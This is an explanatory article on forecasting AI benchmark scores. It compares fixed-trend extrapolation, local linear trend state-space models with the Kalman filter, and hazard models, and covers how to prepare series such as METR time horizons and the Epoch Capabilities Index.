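# Forecasting AI benchmark scores with time-varying hazard and state-space models

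## Fixed trends, drifting parameters and hazards

Forecasting AI benchmark scores means using past results on standard tests to estimate how later AI models will score. Forecasters usually fit a line or curve to past results and extend it. Two other statistical methods are state-space models, which let the rate of progress change over time, and hazard models, which estimate how likely an event, such as a new record, is in the next month or year. Forecasters can use all three methods to study what the best AI model will score in a year and how uncertain that forecast is.

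### Benchmarks and the frontier

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) argues that a score depends on the version of the test, the protocol (the prompt, tools, computing budget and scorer) and the date, as well as on the model. A change in the protocol can move the score even when the model stays the same, so a forecast of next year's score is partly a forecast of how people will run the test.

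Most forecasts concern the best model rather than the typical one. The frontier series is the best score reached by any model up to each date. One example uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's o3-pro set a record of 148.75 in June 2025. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.42 in July, which left the frontier unchanged, and GPT-5 raised it to 150.00 in August. The series never falls, rises in uneven steps, and is short, with a handful of new records in a good year. Having just a dozen or two data points limits how much any method below can estimate about the process behind them.

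### Extending a fixed curve

Trend extrapolation fits one curve with constant parameters to past scores and extends it. For a straight line, the parameters are a starting level and a growth rate. The method assumes that the growth rate was the same throughout the fitted period and will stay the same, and that scores scatter around a smooth path.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates, using only models that were state of the art at release, that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on its own capability scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A rise of 0.55 units is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper then extends the trend for three years. Multiplying the interval by three gives a rise of 1.35 to 2.01 units, but this range covers only uncertainty about a single constant rate. It does not allow for the rate changing during those three years, which the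 paper says could happen if AI systems start to speed up AI research.

A fixed trend's forecast can depend heavily on the starting date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Over one year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by a little over three and the faster one by almost eleven. Both lines may fit their own years well, but fitting a fixed line doesn't determine which years are still evidence about the next one. The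 forecaster has to decide that beforehand by choosing the window.

Ceilings cause a cruder failure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recount that GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 86.4% in 2023. A straight line through those two points passes 100% during 2024. What actually happened is that many frontier models bunched up in the high 80s. (A curve that flattens near the ceiling avoids this particular absurdity, though its parameters are just as constant.)

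There is still a decent case for the simple method. Sarma and colleagues note that similar extrapolations have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, with Moore's Law as the standard example, and a line with two parameters is hard to overfit. They object that the method assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

### Letting the growth rate drift

A state-space model treats each benchmark score as a noisy measurement of an unobserved state that changes over time, such as the true level of the frontier and its current growth rate.

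The most relevant model here is the local linear trend, a state-space model whose level and slope both drift at random. Durbin (2004) describes it in *Introduction to state space time series analysis*. The observed score is the level plus noise. The next level is the present level plus the slope and a random shock, and the next slope is the present slope plus its own shock. If both kinds of shock are zero, the model reduces to a straight line with noise around it. The fixed trend is therefore a special case of the dynamic model, and choosing between them means estimating how large the shocks are.

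The Kalman filter updates the estimated state after each new observation. It forecasts the next score, then corrects the estimate by adding a share of the forecast error. This share is called the gain. If the forecast was 150 and the new score is 154, a gain of 0.25 raises the estimated level to 151 and a gain of 0.75 raises it to 153. The gain is small when the scores are very noisy, since a large error is then probably due to noise, and large when the state changes a lot. In a local linear trend, the filter also corrects the slope by another share of the same error.

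A state-space model therefore gives recent scores more weight. In the simplest case, a level with no slope and a steady gain of one half, the latest score gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. Fitting an ordinary line penalizes a one-point miss equally whether it occurred in 2019 or last month.

The two models also differ in how fast their forecast intervals widen. In either model, if the estimated slope is 3 points a year too high, the forecast will be 3 points off after one year and 9 points off after three. A fixed line's intervals widen only because of this possible error in the slope estimate. The local linear trend also allows the slope itself to change, so its intervals widen faster than in proportion to the distance ahead.

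A model with a drifting slope must estimate the size of the shocks from the same short series it uses to estimate the level and the slope, and with a dozen records that estimate can be very poor. An estimate that is too small reduces the model to a straight line, while one that is too large makes the forecast too wide to be useful. A drifting slope also gives no advance warning of a change, because the filter responds only once scores have begun to reflect it.

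Kalman's *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960) gave a recursive solution for estimating a changing quantity from a sequence of noisy readings. McGee and Schmidt's *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace* (1985) reports that the first publicly known application was at NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s. Navigation became the filter's classic use, and statisticians later applied it to economic and social data. Harvey's book *Forecasting, Structural Time Series Models and the Kalman Filter* (1989) developed "structural" models from explicit components such as trends and seasonal patterns, each with a meaning that readers can check against the world. Mike West and Jeff Harrison developed a Bayesian treatment of much the same models under the name "dynamic linear models".

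### Jumps and bends

Small random shocks can describe a growth rate that drifts gradually, but they describe sudden breaks poorly. Such breaks come in two forms. A level shift is a one-off jump that leaves the later growth rate unchanged, while a slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate.

Durbin's running example, the monthly number of car drivers killed or seriously injured in Great Britain from 1969 to 1984, contains a level shift. The number drops abruptly in early 1983, when a seat-belt law came into force. Because Durbin and Harvey knew the date of the law, they could give it its own term in the model, which kept the drop out of the slowly moving trend. The ECI is an example of a slope change. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before.

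A level shift and a slope change can look alike at first but lead to different forecasts. Take a series that stands at 100 and gains 10 points a year. A level shift of 8 points puts it at 118 after one year and 128 after two. A slope change to 18 points a year also puts it at 118 after one year, but at 136 after two. A forecaster with only a couple of records from that first year might be unable to tell which had happened. A plain local linear trend model will tend to attribute part of a jump to faster growth, and its forecasts will then be too high for a while.

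A real episode can also combine a jump in level with a change in trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On three of the measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. On the fourth, a set of unusual coding tasks, a single straight line fitted best, but a break would have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data.

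### Two kinds of hazard

Sometimes when something will happen matters more than how high the score will be, for example when a model will first pass 90% on a test or when the current record will be beaten. Survival analysis deals with such questions. It grew out of insurers' life tables and medical trials, where many patients are still alive when the study ends. It can use the fact that an event has not happened yet as information, which suits a benchmark threshold that no model has crossed.

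The central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which an event occurs at a given moment among cases where it has not yet occurred. For a very short interval Δ,

h(t) = P(event between t and t + Δ, given no event before t) / Δ

If 100 benchmarks are unsolved at New Year and models solve 10 of them in January, the monthly hazard is 10 out of 100, or 10%. In February they solve 9 of the remaining 90, so the count falls slightly but the hazard is still 10%. In March they solve 16 of the remaining 81, and the hazard roughly doubles. The raw counts alone would suggest a slowdown in February, but the hazard is conditional on "no event before", so each month's rate is calculated only from the benchmarks still unsolved when the month began.

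Forecasts of AI progress use hazards in two unrelated ways. One is the event hazard, the rate at which an event occurs in calendar time, given that it has not yet occurred. For record scores, the wait starts again after each new record. Epoch AI's table shows a new best ECI score on one date in 2023, on six dates in 2024 and on six in 2025, so the average hazard of a new record rose from about 0.08 a month to 0.5 a month. If the hazard stayed at 0.5, the chance of at least one new record would be about 39% within a month and 78% within three. The one-month chance is below 50% because some months would bring more than one record. The hazard does not predict how large the next improvement will be. o1 beat the previous best by almost 6 points, while GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by a third of a point, though the interval around GPT-5 Pro's score is more than four points wide.

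Explaining why the hazard changes takes more data than counting events. Costa planned to forecast AI milestones as events and relate progress to the computing power used in training. Only seven of the 62 systems in his record had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so he wrote an audit of the evidence instead.

A within-task hazard is the rate at which an AI agent fails as it works through a task, with progress measured in human working time rather than by calendar date. If an agent has a constant hazard and a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person one hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. It then has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 12.5% chance of completing a three-hour one. If the hazard decreased as the task went on, the agent would do better than this on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates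 drop as tasks get longer, but they described the drop with a logistic curve and did not posit a hazard.

The two meanings of "hazard" are easy to confuse, and confusing them is a serious mistake. "The hazard has halved" means that an agent has become more reliable if the hazard is failures per hour of work, but that the frontier has slowed down if it is records per month.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

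Every method here can produce an interval as well as a single number, and the interval should be tested separately. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% intervals contain about 80% of outcomes. Of twenty independent 80% intervals, about sixteen should contain the outcome. The intervals are too narrow if only ten do, and probably too wide if all twenty do. Calibrated intervals can still be too vague to inform any decision, so evaluators usually check the size of the errors as well.

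Forecasters can get some of the evidence from past data instead of waiting years for twenty outcomes. An expanding-window test fits a model to data up to a date, scores it on later data, then moves the date forward and repeats. This way, a curve gets no credit for matching the scores it was fitted to. Epoch AI ran such a test on its four measures, adding one observation at a time and judging each curve mainly by its errors over the following six months. All eight candidates, which ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, had constant parameters once fitted, and none was a state-space model.

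## Preparing a benchmark series for forecasting

Every method described so far starts from a series of dates and scores. How forecasters compile that series can change the estimated growth rate, apart from any effect of the model they choose.

### Choosing a scale

Raw percentages compress progress near the ceiling. A model that goes from 50% to 60% gains ten points and one that goes from 90% to 95% gains only five, yet the second has halved its errors. The usual repair is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

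logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the logit scale, the step from 50% to 60% is 0.41 and the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75. A forecast made in logits also can't exceed 100% when converted back to a percentage.

The two MMLU scores that produced an impossible forecast earlier, 43% in 2020 and 86.4% in 2023, have logits of −0.28 and 1.85. A straight line through these logits rises by 0.71 a year, which converts back to scores of about 93% in 2024 and 96% in 2025. These forecasts are below 100% but still too high, since many frontier models clustered in the high 80s.

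Part of the problem may be that 100% is the wrong ceiling. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, and random guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%. If MMLU's usable range ran from 25% to a hypothetical 92%, the same two scores would give a forecast of 90% for 2024. Scores well below the ceiling provide very little information about where it is.

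The logit changes the noise as well. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error from sampling is about 2.2 points for a model that scores 50% and 0.6 points for one that scores 98%, so raw percentages look most precise near the top. In logits the order reverses, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.32. A state-space model that assumes one constant noise level for a series in logits will therefore overreact to the latest scores. (At exactly 100% the logit is infinite, and the forecaster has to model the counts of right and wrong answers instead.)

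Forecasters take the logarithm of time horizons because horizons have no upper bound and have grown exponentially. With base-2 logarithms, one unit is one doubling. In the table METR (2026) published in January, the 50% horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The second increase is more than four times the first in minutes, but it is smaller in doublings (2.4 against 4.1).

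### Putting many tests on one scale

A single test covers only a few years of progress. Early models score near zero on a hard one, and later models all score near the top of an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by estimating a latent index, a capability number that no test measures directly but that accounts for scores on many tests at once. Its equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

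Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the inverse of the logit, so under this equation a score's logit rises linearly with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-5 (capability 2.65 in the paper's table) would score 88% and the original GPT-4 (1.60) would score 23%.

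Overlapping scores make it possible to compare models that share no benchmark. If an old model and a middling one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the middling model links the other two. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and excludes any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A least-squares fit then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

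The zero point and unit size of the capability and difficulty scale are arbitrary. For example, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The paper fixes both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit does not use release dates, so the nearly linear rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

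Extended for three years at the 0.55 units a year mentioned earlier, that rise puts the frontier at about 4.4 units in October 2028. Few people have any intuition for 4.4 units, so the paper also fits a map from capability to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit is good (R² = 0.85), and the paper's converted forecast for 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This conversion is less trustworthy than the index itself, because an error of 0.1 units in capability changes the horizon by 45%, and a capability of 4.4 is far beyond that of any model used to fit the map. The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours, rather than 17 weeks. The text also gives a doubling time of around five months, while the formula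 implies four.

Epoch AI uses the same method for the continuously updated ECI, but with a different zero and unit. A growth rate of 0.55 units a year must therefore be converted before it can be compared with a growth rate in ECI points. For a rough sense of scale, the commentator Naam relays a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

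Each new score added to a latent index enters a joint fit, so it can change the estimates for old models too. The forecaster should therefore save a dated copy of the whole series. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high at first, because few models have done well on them yet. A single number also can't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. The paper found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The choice of benchmarks can therefore affect which company seems to lead.

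### All releases or only records

Forecasters who care about the frontier usually keep only the models that set a record, which changes the statistical properties of the series.

Suppose ten models are released in sequence, all with a true level of exactly 100, and each test result has random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best score so far averages 100 after the first model, 101.1 after the second, 102.3 after the fifth and 103.1 after the tenth. A curve fitted to these records would show slowing growth, even though the models are not improving. Real progress makes this bias matter less, but the current record score is still more likely to be above the model's true level than below it.

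The usual form of the local linear trend assumes that noise is symmetric, so a score is as likely to fall below the true level as above it. If the series includes all scores, a lucky result 3 points too high tends to be followed by lower ones, which bring the Kalman filter's estimate back down. A series of records leaves out those lower results, so the lucky score stands until another beats it. Repeating the record every month to fill the gaps makes the problem worse, because the filter then treats one measurement as five or six independent ones.

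A better approach is to give the filter every competitive model's score and let the unobserved level represent the frontier. A series of record scores omits Grok 4's ECI score because o3-pro had already scored higher, but Grok 4's score was still useful evidence that the frontier had not jumped that month.

If a series includes every release, its trend depends partly on how many small, cheap models were tested. These models can score lower than their larger counterparts. On the Rosetta scale, for example, GPT-4o-mini scores 1.66 and GPT-4o scores 1.77. A fixed rule, such as "the strongest general model from each of five named developers", avoids this problem as long as the forecaster writes it down before looking at the results.

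Some selection happens before the data reach the forecaster. When a model has scores under several settings, the Rosetta dataset keeps the highest, which repeats the record problem on a smaller scale. METR doesn't test every model, so a "frontier" drawn from its results covers only the models it had time to measure. On the page where it publishes new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon.

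Each score also needs two dates. The model's release date is the natural one for fitting a trend, but an expanding-window test also needs the date the score became public. Otherwise, the forecast will use scores that weren't yet available. For example, GPT-5.2 came out around December 2025, but METR only added its time horizon on 4 February 2026, so a simulated forecast from mid-January has to exclude it.

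### When the test itself changes

METR published its first series, now called Time Horizon 1.0, in March 2025 and replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and it moved to different testing software, though it attributes only a small share of the changes in the estimates to the software. It re-estimated 14 of the original 33 models. These are some of the 50% horizons, in minutes:

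| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose, so the trend steepened. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though no new models were added. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

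Mixing values from the two versions in one series can exaggerate growth. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rises by a factor of 2.1 in version 1.0 and 1.5 in version 1.1. Using the version 1.0 value for GPT-5 and the version 1.1 value for Opus 4.5 gives a factor of 2.3, which is higher than in either version.

Costa tested whether a single correction factor could join the old and new versions by regressing the logarithm of the new value on the logarithm of the old for the seven systems in his record that have a horizon in both. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which a single level-shift term in the model could absorb. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, two models a factor of 8 apart on the old version are about a factor of 12 apart on the new one. The growth rate changes along with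 the level, so a correct splice has to scale the logarithms of the old series as well as shift them.

Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. His regression also assumes the old horizons have no error, which tends to make the estimated slope too low.

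The choice of scale can even decide whether two tests seem to differ by a simple shift. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. In logits the slope was 0.976, close to a pure shift. In raw percentages it was 1.312, and in plain logarithms 1.984. A forecaster who joins the two tests should therefore pick the scale first and check the link on that scale. (With six systems, the interval around the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so "close to a pure shift" is only a fair guess.)

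The rest of Costa's audit, which covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, concerns forecasters who want to explain progress as well as extrapolate it. Only seven systems in his record have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, because open and closed systems tend to lack different figures. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate but no horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon but only eight have a compute estimate. Filling the gaps statistically would mean assuming that companies withhold compute figures at random, which is hard to believe.

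This is why Costa's planned forecast of milestones as events failed. The data could not statistically identify the relationship, because more compute, better algorithms, more computation at answering time and changes in the test could all account for the same seven points. Costa allows that a model based only on release dates may still be useful. Such a model doesn't need the missing compute figures, but it can't predict what would happen if compute growth slowed.

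He also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative events in his record, or 73%, come from METR's programme. That share reflects his own selection, not the whole literature, but the statistical problem applies more widely. If METR's tasks happen to suit current models, every horizon in the series will be too high. Fifty-two measurements with a shared error contain much less information than 52 independent ones, so a model that treats them as independent will produce uncertainty intervals that are too narrow.

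### Corrections and readings near the limit

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated horizons. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its successes and failures predicts a 50% chance of success. The fitting procedure had included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. According to METR's account of the correction, removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

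A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress if horizons double every four months. That is small for a single reading, but the cuts fall mainly on the latest values in the series, where they lower the fitted slope and where a Kalman filter puts most of its weight. A forecaster who mixes values downloaded in February with values downloaded in April would see a false slowdown.

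Claude Opus 4.6 best illustrates how fragile the recent values are. Its corrected horizon is about 12 hours, but METR got 7 hours 11 minutes when it used only the tasks that it keeps private. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results, yet the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve, which lengthened the estimated horizon.

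Task lengths are uncertain too. METR timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By its analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high. METR's rough correction for this lowers the time horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

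These are reasons to give each score its own noise level. The 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the January table runs from 32 to 106 minutes, a span of 1.7 doublings. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 3.7 doublings, so the noise variance is more than four times as large. With one average noise level for both, a filter would give the Opus 4.6 score far too much weight. However, the intervals overstate the noise in comparisons between models, because they mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite, and all the models are tested on largely the same tasks.

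Eventually the suite has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called version 1.1 nearly saturated, and the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its result is best read as "at least 16 hours".

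Statisticians call this a censored observation, meaning the value lies an unknown distance beyond some limit. Entering it as exactly 16 hours is a mistake. Suppose the forecasting model predicted a median of 20 hours for Mythos Preview, with a standard deviation of one doubling. Entering exactly 16 would lower the filter's estimate, whereas entering "at least 16" would rule out only the part of the forecast below 16 hours and raise the median to about 28. If several strong models in a row were entered as exactly 16, the series would show a false plateau at 16 hours. Dropping the censored models doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the strongest ones.

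To fit a fixed curve, we can replace that data point's usual likelihood term with the probability that the horizon exceeds 16 hours. The ordinary Kalman filter cannot take an inequality as an observation, so it needs an extension or a different fitting method. The 16-hour bound is itself uncertain, because METR's measurements become unreliable at that point, and a model measured at 16 hours might have a true horizon of 12. In a hazard model for the first system to pass 24 hours, the same reading means that the event may already have happened without anyone being able to confirm it.

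Another option is to forecast a different series, such as the 80% time horizon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to claims that Mythos Preview has "broken" the chart, since the suite runs out only at the 50% success level and leaves plenty of room at 80%. The 80% chart that Naam reproduces supports this, with Mythos Preview at about 4 hours. However, 80% horizons depend more on the exact shape of the curve. METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double them for recent models, while lowering the 50% horizons by up to 35%. If such errors are about the same proportion for every model, they shift the logarithmic series up or down without changing its growth rate, so they matter less for forecasting the trend than for estimating the level.

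METR's own remedy was a harder suite. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgment, on which models did worse than on coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now manage tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, so these figures are third-hand.

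The forecaster should treat the November values as the start of a new series until a good number of models, ranging from weak to strong, have horizons on both suites. Appending the 40-hour horizon to the old series would show a rise of 1.7 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, but an unknown part of that rise comes from the new tasks.

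## Fitting and checking a fixed trend

The simplest way to forecast is to fit one curve to the prepared series and extend it. A state-space model is worth the extra work only if it forecasts better than this baseline. For a fair comparison, the forecaster should fit the baseline carefully and give it a realistic prediction interval.

### Four common curves

In these formulas, y is the score on the chosen scale, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates from the data.

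| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | b | The same gain every year, without limit |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | b + 2ct | If c is positive, growth speeds up by 2c each year; if negative, scores eventually fall |
| Sigmoid | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | ky(1 − y/L) | Growth is fastest at time m, when y is half of L, then fades as y nears the ceiling L |
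| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(s − t) | b/(s − t)² | y becomes infinite at date s |

The meaning of each curve depends on the scale of y. If y is the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means exponential growth with a constant doubling time, and a quadratic that rises ever more steeply means that the doubling time is shrinking.

The hyperbola is the most extreme of the four. Suppose a series now gains 3 points a year and the fitted date s is four years away. Its growth rate will be 5.3 points a year after one year, 12 after two and 48 after three. The curve must fail before s because no real score becomes infinite, but it can describe a period in which each gain speeds up the next.

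The early part of a sigmoid is hard to tell from an exponential. A sigmoid's percentage shortfall from the matching exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the inflection point. A 50% shortfall is only one doubling, while the 95% interval around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans 3.7 doublings. Kwa and colleagues therefore considered it essentially impossible to predict when the horizon would plateau, or whether it would, from data that showed no levelling off.

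They chose an exponential for their own forecast because it explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. With only 12 frontier models, they expected curves with more parameters to overfit. The small sample is a sensible reason to use only two parameters, but a close fit is weak evidence for a forecast, since almost any rising curve fits a steadily rising series well.

### A straight line and its interval

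A small example shows what the baseline involves. In the version 1.1 table that METR published in January 2026, four models set a record during 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February (60 minutes), o3 in April (121), GPT-5 in August (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 in November (320). Take base-2 logarithms of the horizons, and write t̄ and ȳ for the average date and the average logarithm. The least-squares slope, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, is

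b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

This gives 0.253 doublings a month, or a doubling time of just under four months. Extended to early February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the line predicts a horizon of about 9 hours, while METR measured about 12.

The interval around a forecast for date t* extends on each side by

q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of points and s is the typical size of the errors around the line, 0.34 doublings. The 1 under the root accounts for noise in the new score, and 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and grows with distance from the data. The multiplier q depends on the confidence level and the number of points. With four points it is 1.89 for an 80% interval and 4.30 for a 95% interval, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval when data are plentiful.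 The 80% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 4.6 to 18 hours, and the 95% interval from 1.9 to 42 hours.

The 12-hour result is well inside both intervals, but one success is weak evidence, particularly when the intervals are this wide. METR's March 2026 correction also lowered recent horizons, so the result isn't fully comparable with the four values used to fit the line. The formula assumes a straight trend and independent errors, so these intervals are, if anything, too narrow.

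A quick check is to drop one model at a time and refit the trend. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time lengthens to 5.2 months and the forecast for Opus 4.6 falls to 7.5 hours. Points at either end of a series have the most influence on the slope. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, applies the same check to its trend. Dropping a single model usually made little difference, but dropping GPT-3.5 lengthened the doubling time substantially and made its interval much wider.

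### Fits to single benchmarks

Forecasts for a single percentage-scored test usually use a sigmoid. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a two-parameter sigmoid, y = σ(ax + b), where x is the release date or another predictor. This fixes the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100%, so the logit of the score is linear in x. The paper first compares forecasting methods on six tests from a public leaderboard, then applies the best one to three tests of AI agents, including SWE-bench Verified.

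In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) also estimated the ceiling. He fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the less symmetrical Gompertz, to the frontier series of five benchmarks. He compared them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises by two points for each parameter, so lower values are better.

| Benchmark | Records | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, linear | Ceiling of the best curve |
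|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

On MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the three curves are within 2.3 points of each other, too close to choose between them. The best HumanEval curve levels off at an impossible 104%. On MATH, the straight line is clearly best, but it must eventually pass 100%, so a forecaster cannot extend it for long.

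Only GPQA Diamond seems to give strong evidence of a bend, with the logistic ahead by 12.9 AIC points, but eight records are very few for fitting a four-parameter curve. The standard small-sample correction to AIC would remove most or all of that lead, depending on whether the noise level counts as a parameter. The estimated ceilings are best treated as rough guesses.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

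AIC is calculated from the same data used to fit a curve, whereas Epoch AI's expanding-window test of April 2026 evaluated curves on later scores. The test's four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2's unusual coding tasks.

Three of its eight candidates were the straight line, the quadratic and the hyperbola above. The other five were:

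- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others;
- a piecewise line, which is either straight or has one break at a date chosen by the fitting procedure;
- a slowly accelerating curve, y = a + t(b + c ln t);
- a power law, y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1;
- an exponential, y = a + be^(ct), which for the time horizon means exponential growth of a quantity that is already a logarithm.

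None of the eight levels off at a ceiling, and Epoch AI constrained the smooth curves so that they could not slow down. The study therefore tests for acceleration and provides little evidence about whether a plateau is coming.

The expanding-window test began with ECI data up to June 2024, time horizons up to January 2024, mathematics results up to September 2024 and WeirdML results up to January 2025. Epoch AI measured accuracy by the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight, for the next score and for all scores within three, six, nine and twelve months. It had chosen six months as the main forecast horizon in advance, which prevented it from picking the one with the most favorable result.

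Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on four versions of each series. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by drawing a line to the next record. The main conclusions held for all four.

The two separate lines, which capture the jump and the faster trend of reasoning models, gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On WeirdML V2, one straight line did best.

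The margins were small, however. Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and counted a curve among the best if it overtook the leader in at least 5% of these trials. On each of the three accelerating measures, several other accelerating curves also did well, so the study supports acceleration but doesn't establish a precise growth rate.

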